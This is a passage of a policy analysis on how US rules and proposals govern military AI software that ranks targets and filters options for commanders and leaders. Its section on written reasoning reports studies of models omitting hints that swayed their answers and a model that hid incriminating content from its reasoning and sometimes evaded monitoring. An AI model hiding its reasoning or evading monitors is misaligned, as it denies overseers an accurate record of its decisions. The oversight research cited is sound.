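The reviews apply only to weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Maven suggests targets but cannot engage them. An officer approves a target, and a crew fires a missile at the coordinates. Under the directive, a person has selected the target, so the missile does not count as autonomous and Maven needs no review. The directive also excludes cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

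The directive focuses on weapons for a good reason, since a machine that picks its own targets may leave nobody able to refuse a strike. But the strike on the Minab school could have fully complied with the directive, because people approved the target and the error was in the target list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software behind a strike as a weapon system itself.

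### A memo on responsible AI

A 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six tenets of "responsible AI", which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. They cover more software than the directive does, applying to decision tools as well as weapons. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of how well the Pentagon was following the tenets.

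The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most projects had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are in a memo, which lacks the status of a department instruction.

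Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for the tenets had filled three of its 10 positions by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete two months later. The working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to the same article. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. The Pentagon has a basis for what Feaver calls police patrols, but very few people to carry them out.

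### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine describes how the armed forces decide what to fire at, so it applies directly to AI systems that filter the options officials see. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without an announcement. Bloomberg reviewed the unclassified but unreleased document in a report that NDTV carried. A new chapter describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, and adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

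The doctrine also says the armed forces must take care "to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. But the passages that Bloomberg quotes set no limit on the age of target data and do not require a commander to learn which candidates the software dropped. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

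It does hold commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area. If a program ranks targets with weights it learned in training, a commander is responsible for priorities that nobody on the staff may have chosen. Commanders therefore have good reason to ask for the weights, or for tests of the program if it has no readable weights.

Another passage suggests that AI can compare data from several platforms to corroborate a report. This would help if the sources were independent. In the ship incident, however, a chatbot combined several sources into a false conclusion. Outside experts cannot check whether the doctrine addresses this danger, because the latest public version dates from 2018.

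### NSPM-11 and the update to the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, on June 5. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest whose contents are known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The defense act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

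A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026). The questions his office published cover matters such as friendly fire and the safety of civilians in countries that host American forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). They are sensible questions about weapons, but the answers would not reveal how a program had chosen the targets or plans it showed an officer.

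The memorandum requires the updated directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A system could meet this requirement by leaving every decision to the right officer, even if it omitted the best option from the list it gave that officer.

NSPM-11 also requires AI systems across the national security agencies to be "controllable", which means that people can monitor how a system works and what it produces, and correct it. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule covers an update that makes a model less likely to suggest a blockade, but not a model that already had that tendency when the government accepted it.

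The memorandum also ordered a policy on the use of AI in national security systems that would match civilian rules where appropriate. The civilian rules are stricter for "high-impact" AI. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applies that label if a system's output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

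If the national security policy adopted this test, it would cover a ranked list of targets, whether or not the program that produced the list was part of a weapon. It might not cover a program that only chose which reports an analyst read, because the official would base the decision on the analyst's memo. Exceptions could also weaken the rule. DHS now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of the department's own policy, including the bans, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy.

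### Congress as a second principal

Congress funds the armed forces and makes laws for them, so it is a principal alongside the president. It has gradually required more information about Directive 3000.09. Besides the briefings on changes, the Pentagon must report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the defense act for 2026 also requires written, unclassified notice within 30 days of any waiver. But these reports cover only what the directive covers, so Congress would learn of a waiver for an attack drone and might not be told about new software that ranks targets for pilots.

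Section 1533 of the same act applies to AI models in general. It orders a team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer to write a standard method for assessing them, covering performance, testing, documentation, security and ethical principles. The method is due by June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Congress set no minimum scores, partly because such standards can quickly go out of date. The Pentagon could therefore test how often a planning tool omits a workable option, but does not have to.

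A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it each year. Maven, with 20,000 users, qualifies. A tool that 40 officers on the Joint Staff used to draft options for the president would not, although it could limit civilian control far more. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The first assessments are also not due until about two years after the act became law in December 2025. A supplier that released a new model every four months would release about six in that time.

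The act also created a steering committee to plan for very advanced AI. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. The committee's report, due on January 31, 2027, must include safeguards "to maintain appropriate human decision-making". As of June 30, 2026, no public document showed whether the committee had been set up or had met.

In June, U.S. Senator Mark Kelly proposed stronger duties in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill would cover any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates. As far as practicable, such a system would have to give operators enough information about its "decision logic" to understand and control it. It would also have to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions so that investigators could review a strike.

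These records could show what a filter removed. If software considered 200 buildings and displayed 50, a reviewer could look at the other 150, provided the Pentagon interpreted "target selection data" to include them. But the bill covers the use of force, which it defines as "kinetic" force against a target. It might not require a record when a planning tool leaves out a blockade or a negotiation. The strictest requirement, certification by the Pentagon's testing director, applies only to weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision.

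The Senate Armed Services Committee put substantial parts of Kelly's bill into its draft of the defense act for 2027. Most of the draft's text on military AI follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the directive's review process into law and require records of the data and logic used to select targets. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) explains that Kelly's provision would effectively override NSPM-11's order to rewrite the directive. Kelly still voted against the defense bill because of its cost and the administration's lack of transparency over the war with Iran.

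The draft would also set up a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Kelly's version borrows from aviation safety reporting and includes cases in which software picked a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked the target. A separate provision protects operators from reprisal for raising concerns. The false report about the Chinese ship would probably count as a near miss. An option that software never displayed would probably go unreported, because nobody would know it was missing.

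The House version has its own incident-reporting program. It also orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

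Both bills expire on January 3, 2027, if Congress does not finish work on them by then. Expiration might only delay the Senate's provisions, because Reed is in line to lead the Armed Services Committee when Democrats take control. A new bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The executive branch may also try to act without Congress. In a November 30 memo about a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, the officials in charge wrote that if legislation was not forthcoming, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that such a command requires authorization by law. Congress prevailed in the dispute over the A-10 aircraft because it controlled the funding. Kelly's bill does not make funding depend on compliance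 and relies on reports and briefings to track whether the Pentagon is complying.

### Nuclear decisions

American nuclear policy has at times explicitly covered systems that filter the options officials see. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Informing a decision includes assessing a missile warning and preparing attack options, and executing it means sending and carrying out the order. The defense act for 2025 contains a narrower policy statement, which protects the principle that people must act to execute a president's decision.

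In 2024, the Biden administration turned the broader promise into a ban for national security agencies, in a framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. NSPM-11's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex that may. Even under the broader promise, an officer who read a machine's assessment aloud to the president might have counted as the human in the loop.

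The Senate draft would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It leaves out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in June. Under the draft, AI could therefore draw up the target lists and damage rules, as the planners in Omaha once did.

Gillibrand's ban would cover AI that filters officials' options, but it could also rule out useful checks. Good software might have exposed the duplication in the Omaha plan years before Franklin Miller's team did. A narrower rule could let AI look for errors in a nuclear plan while people choose the targets and damage levels.

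### Commitments between states

Formal talks between states have also concentrated on weapons. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026 and planned to consider the next steps in Geneva in November. The ICRC notes that using AI only for intelligence analysis does not necessarily make a system an autonomous weapon, so a treaty based on such a definition might not cover decision-support software. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, have a broader scope, but their declarations are not binding. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed one in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but the United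 States and China did not. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Both rely on the word "appropriate", as the American directive does, without defining it. dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* reports that Washington proposed in September that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

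### Who could be punished

The table shows what each American rule covers and who could face a penalty if a filter misled a decision-maker. Several entries are inferences because most of these rules do not specify penalties.

| Rule | Does it reach the filter? | Who could face a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, only weapon systems | Those who field a weapon without the required review, but not those who set up a ranking program |
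| Responsible AI memo, 2021 | Yes, as guidance | Probably nobody, since it is not an instruction |
| Targeting doctrine, 2026 | Yes, in general terms | The commander |
| NSPM-11 | Partly | A supplier, which could lose its contracts, or an official who ignored the president's order |
| Section 1533 | Yes, for systems with at least 500 users | No specified person, though Congress can question officials and withhold money |
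| Senate draft for 2027 | Yes, for the use of force | Probably commanders and operators |
| Senate draft's nuclear ban | No, only the decision to launch or detonate | Whoever gave that decision to AI |

There is no public record of the US government punishing an officer, official or company because a filter misled someone. The Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab, and it is unknown whether the analyst in the ship incident was penalized. The government did punish Anthropic three months before NSPM-11, but for limits the company had stated openly.

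NSPM-11 would rarely allow the government to punish a supplier for a single bad omission. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year for critical uses. Suppliers that the military cannot easily replace are therefore the most likely to get waivers, which weakens the threat that they will lose their contracts.

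Commanders are easier to punish, but they may know little about the fault, because a general who approves a strike usually has not set the program's weights or maintained its database. Punishing the general could still improve the filter if other commanders then refused to use lists they could not check. It could also lead them to avoid useful software, or to not report near misses to a repository meant to collect them.

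### The case against more rules

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth argues for fewer restrictions because "speed wins" and moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". In his memorandum, Trump blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for delaying AI and warns that competitors use the technology with little regard for human oversight. Officials who hold this view fear that an American commander will still be waiting for approval when an enemy attacks.

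This argument is strongest for defense against incoming missiles, when a person may have only seconds to act. Even Kelly's bill would not prohibit autonomous systems that intercept them, as long as their design includes human supervision. The argument is weaker for political decisions that take hours or weeks. Software can record rejected options without delaying anyone, and testers can examine a model before a crisis. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows users what a system does well and badly.

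Adversaries' progress is a reason to adopt good tools quickly, but a rival gains little from receiving bad options sooner. A rival whose software is both faster and reliable poses a harder problem. The United States would then need to test how reliable its own software is before deciding how much checking it could give up.

Opponents of new rules can also point out that the chain of command already makes people accountable. NSPM-11 describes an "unbroken chain" from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. New councils and committees could make it less clear who is in charge. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, complained in 2025 that the Pentagon "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

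That is a good reason to avoid creating more committees, but also to keep better records. A superior can hold a commander to account for ignoring a warning or choosing a bad target because both leave evidence. If software removed a better option and kept no record, the superior and the commander may never find out. A rule requiring rejected options to be preserved would help the existing chain of command find such cases.

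The GAO's findings support a more practical objection, that the Pentagon has not fully carried out its existing guidance. New requirements would add work for offices that are already understaffed. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's testing director responsible for checking that covered systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration's latest budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two thirds.

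## Proposals for keeping control of the filter

Most current rules require human judgment but do not specify who must examine the options that software drops. Proposals to fill this gap would make one person answerable for the software, move human choices to an earlier stage, forbid software from offering only one option, compare rival models, or preserve discarded options for inspection. No published trial seems to have tested any of these on political leaders. The evidence comes mostly from studies of pilots, students and doctors, and from tests of AI models.

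### A named person for each use

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. A specific person in the chain of command would be accountable whenever AI generates a target or recommends lethal force. Operators would review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting process, lawyers would review the software, and the armed forces would keep logs and a readable record of the model's reasoning.

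Naming someone in advance would strengthen deterrence, because a named person cannot so easily blame the software for an omission.

It is less clear that accountability makes people check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerized aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes misled them. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but they may simply have been more conscientious already. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result with 52 students in a simulated combat task. They made more errors with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time than with one that was right 80 percent, but accountability removed the difference. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180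 people, changing incentives also reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Putting an official's name on a form may therefore achieve little unless the official expects consequences.

The reviews would take a lot of staff time but would be feasible. If staff spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets at each of three stages, they need 500 hours, or 42 people working a 12-hour shift. The accountable officer could not do all the reviews personally and would have to answer for other people's checks and for a program that somebody else configured. That is fair only if the officer can inspect the settings and stop the list. It may make more sense to make one person accountable for the settings and another for each strike.

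### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps resemble an officer's working notes and are worth keeping. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that read them catch far more than monitors that see only a model's actions and final answers.

But the notes can leave out what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as an answer the user seemed to favor. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. These rates also vary with how researchers classify an acknowledgment. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers,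 so an office that stores only the answers would lose most of the acknowledgments.

Honest notes can also be hard to interpret. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step mattered by restarting small models from that point 50 times and counting how often they reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, two sentences in which the model checked for errors looked equally important, but one changed nothing and the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. AI judges that read the text often could not tell which steps mattered. The problems were mathematical, so the result may not fully apply to military planning.

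Newer models may make the record less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controlled its written reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra's design, which repeats some of its internal computation, could encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

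The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish standard tests of how well people can monitor their models, and avoid training the models' reasoning to "look nice". A ministry could make both a condition of purchase.

Auditors can also check a model's explanation by changing the input and running the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this automatically. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigators renamed two parameters, it misdescribed the program in only 1 of 30, which showed that the names had misled it. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI predict the effects of such changes.

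Suppose a minister's request hints at a preference for a strike, and the model's list omits the blockade. Staff could remove the hint and run the request 30 more times to see whether the blockade appears. The log should therefore hold the original request, the data, the settings and the exact version of the model. Staff can use the model's written reasoning to decide what to investigate, but it doesn't prove why the blockade is missing.

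### Goals and weights set in advance

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that approving a strike at the end comes too late, and approving every intermediate step takes too long. They propose that people build the commander's intent, policy limits and acceptable risks into the software before it runs.

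Annett and Giordano model the software's behavior as a spectrum, *A*(*f*). Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the aim of the mission, and high frequencies for quick reactions to events. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), strengthens or weakens each frequency to produce the governed behavior, *S*(*f*). If the weighting works by multiplication, a weight of 1 leaves a type of behavior unchanged and a weight of 0.2 reduces it to a fifth. They do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision or how to turn an instruction such as "avoid a wider war" into a weight, and they report no trial.

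Annett and Giordano (2026) add more practical measures in *Losing the Loop*, including decision logs that auditors can check and points at which the software must stop and wait for a person if a conflict escalates past a set level. They would also give the software less autonomy in high-risk missions.

The idea is useful even without the formula. In the strait crisis, a tiny change in one weight replaced a strike with a show of force. Setting that weight is a political choice, and a leader could make it in one meeting instead of approving hundreds of outputs. But few people could say in the abstract whether 0.49 or 0.51 is right, so staff should show the leader the menu each setting produces.

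Even a well-chosen goal can produce bad results when it is built into software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a system might learn to favor low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. A system trained to follow existing doctrine might also perform badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues more broadly that no algorithm can account for every condition in advance. CSET therefore recommends that commanders authorize a system for a particular time, place and context, and prepare their forces to change the settings as conditions change.

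A leader's instructions would also pass through several people. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) describe "integrators", who connect the developers of a military AI system with its users. Integrators would probably translate a minister's aims into settings, as the planners in Omaha translated presidential guidance into damage rules. Annett and Giordano acknowledge that moving human authority into design spreads it among designers, commanders and operators, and makes it harder to tell who caused an outcome. Requiring one official to sign the settings would reduce that problem.

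### Options without a recommendation

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, would restrict AI to being an "option generator". It could list each option's advantages and drawbacks but could never present only one option, because a single option "becomes the voice of authority". They hope a range of options would help people who, under stress, see only two choices when more exist. They do not discuss ranking, so a ban on ranked lists would go further than their proposal.

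French and Lindsay cite a flight-simulator study in which participants with an automated aid noticed 59 percent of the problems the aid failed to announce, while participants without one noticed 97 percent. Having the aid made people less likely to look for problems themselves. A list of three options might likewise make officials less likely to look for others, just as a single option might.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether less directive advice leads to better medical decisions. They gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI system gave each physician a single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. Five experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

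| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Expected share if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. The other differences between groups, including all those involving unaided physicians, could be due to chance. Still, the list of options brought no visible benefit. Physicians who saw a poor single recommendation often chose a similar but better treatment, and some said the advice made them think harder about the patient.

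This counts against the idea that one option always dominates a person's judgment. But the physicians knew the alternatives, which differed mainly in the amounts of fluid and medication. A president who is offered only a limited strike may know much less about the alternatives.

Narrowing the options can even improve people's decisions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,600 people played a game about containing a wildfire. For some players, software scored every move and blocked those that scored too far below the best one. These players did about 30 percent better than players without this help, and slightly better than the AI did alone.

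The game had one agreed score, and the researchers could use results from thousands of rounds to find out how many moves to leave open. Political crises have no agreed score and can't be repeated thousands of times. If the same method filtered the strait options with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the blockade would be 55 percent of the way down from the best score to the worst. A cutoff at 50 percent would remove it and one at 60 percent would keep it, and no record of similar crises would show which cutoff was better.

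A rule against showing a leader only one option would impose almost no burden, but three versions of the same strike would satisfy it. Removing the ranking would also fall short, because if software produced 60 unranked plans, an aide would have to shorten the list. A stronger rule would require options that serve different goals, each with a sentence on what the leader would give up by choosing it.

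### Rival models and framings

In 2009, Obama heard about the 20,000-troop option because Biden and Cartwright had developed it outside the main planning process. Software makes a second list much easier to produce. An office could give the same crisis to several models, or ask one model to plan separately for reopening the strait and for avoiding a war, and then show the leader where the lists differ.

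This works only if the models make different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

A standard formula shows what this means for a leader who consults several advisers. If the errors of *n* equally good advisers correlate at *r*, their average is as informative as the average of

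*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent advisers. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent advisers, while three people at 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Spiro tested older models, but other work finds the same pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, answers from different small models had errors that correlated at 0.59. Thirty such answers were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

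Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), panels of three models sometimes gave the same wrong medical answer with high confidence.

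For 98.4 percent of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer. A leader needs a good option to be on the list, even if most models miss it, so an office should combine the models' lists and keep the options that only one model proposed. However, the test was multiple choice, so the models only had to pick the right answer, whereas a model drafting options has to generate it.

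Buying models from different companies may not ensure variety. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues that related models tend to share failures, and gives an example in which a varied group of models succeeds where a group of more accurate but similar models fails. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found no such benefit from using a checker from a different model family. Pairing a hesitant model with a more decisive one helped more. That study covered only six arrangements, so an office would do better to measure how often its own candidate models miss the same options.

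A human team costs more than another model but may add more variety. The combined forecasts of people on the platform Spiro used were also much more accurate than the forecasts of any of the three models. Those people were unusually skilled, so ordinary staff might not do as well.

### An audit of discarded options

Officials could also order software to keep every option it drops, along with the reason, and have auditors examine a random sample. The size of the sample depends on how common wrongful discards are. If a share *p* of the discarded options should have stayed on the list, a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them with probability

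1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 5 percent of the discarded options should have been kept, a random sample of 59 discarded options has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, because 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95. If only 1 percent should have been kept, the same chance requires a sample of about 299. At half an hour per option, the smaller audit takes about 30 hours and the larger one about 150, which a small office could manage.

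The calculation assumes that the log is complete, the sample is random, and the log is much larger than the sample. A sample of the same size is more likely to include a wrongly discarded option when the log is short. If five of 100 discarded options were wrong, a sample of 59 would include at least one of them 99 percent of the time.

Above all, the calculation assumes that auditors recognize every wrongful discard they review. If they recognize only half, they need to review about twice as many options.

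| Discarded options that should have stayed | Wrongful discards that auditors recognize | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 59 |
| 5% | Half | 119 |
| 1% | All | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 598 |

It is hard to tell whether a plan was wrongly discarded because nobody can observe how it would have turned out. A workable test is whether a well-informed official would have wanted to see the option before deciding. Auditors could apply this test to a mix of discarded options and options that reached the leader, without knowing which were which. If they conclude that the same share of each group was worth seeing, the filter is probably choosing no better than chance.

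A faulty filter can still pass an audit. If auditors find no wrongful discards in a random sample of 59 options, the true rate could still be close to 5 percent, or nearly 500 in a log of 10,000. Random sampling is also as likely to pick a trivial option as a vital one. If that log contained a single blockade, a sample of 59 would have only a 0.6 percent chance of including it. Auditors should therefore also search for types of action that the leader never saw, such as negotiations, sanctions and blockades.

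The log does not include options that the software never generated. A program that only pairs weapons with targets, for example, would not generate a blockade. To detect such gaps, experienced planners would have to write their own list of options before seeing the software's. Auditors could also run the software on past crises and check whether it proposes the options that people considered at the time.

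### Who should do the auditing

CSET recommends that military units appoint responsible AI officers, who would record incidents and report them to a higher authority. These officers could ensure that the logs are complete, but they would serve under the commanders whose lists they were checking. CSET also recommends qualifying exams for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of the units that use these systems.

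A team that reports to the minister could better judge whether the options served the minister's aims, as Franklin Miller's team did with the nuclear plan. It could also change the settings quickly. But it would have little independence if the minister had caused the problem by demanding speed or cutting reviewers. An inspector general could investigate such a case more freely, though usually after the decision. Legislators can demand answers and withhold money, but they would need specialist staff with security clearances, even if Congress passed the pending bills requiring the Pentagon to keep the records.

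The ministry could run routine audits, with an inspector general repeating some of them and sending the results to the legislature. Each audit team would need someone who can rerun the software, a planner who can judge whether an option is workable, and someone who understands the political aims. It would also need access to the data, weights, instructions and model versions. A government with "decision sovereignty" could keep these itself instead of asking its supplier for them.

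Armed forces already do something similar after serious mistakes. War on the Rocks cites the 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. An investigator cannot do this if nobody can follow how a system arrived at a target.

### Secrecy and speed

An enemy who obtained a log of rejected options could learn what a government had considered and why it had held back. A leak could also embarrass a president who had rejected a harsh option, or had never seen a mild one. Officers who feared this might keep unusual ideas out of the software, which would leave officials with fewer options. Governments can reduce these risks by keeping the full log on a classified system, limiting who can search it and giving most legislators only the totals. Armed forces already store target lists and war plans that are just as sensitive, which weakens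 the argument for keeping no log on grounds of secrecy.

The need for speed is mainly an objection to the human review, not to the log. At five minutes each, 59 entries take one person about five hours. For a decision that takes weeks, auditors can finish before the leader chooses. In a fast air campaign, they may find an error only after the strike, so they should test the system in exercises beforehand and take new samples every day.

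That daily sample would probably miss a rare error in the approved list. If one target in a list of 1,000 is really a school, a random sample of 59 has about a 6 percent chance of including it. As with the Minab list, reviewers would do better to start with the entries that had gone unchecked the longest.
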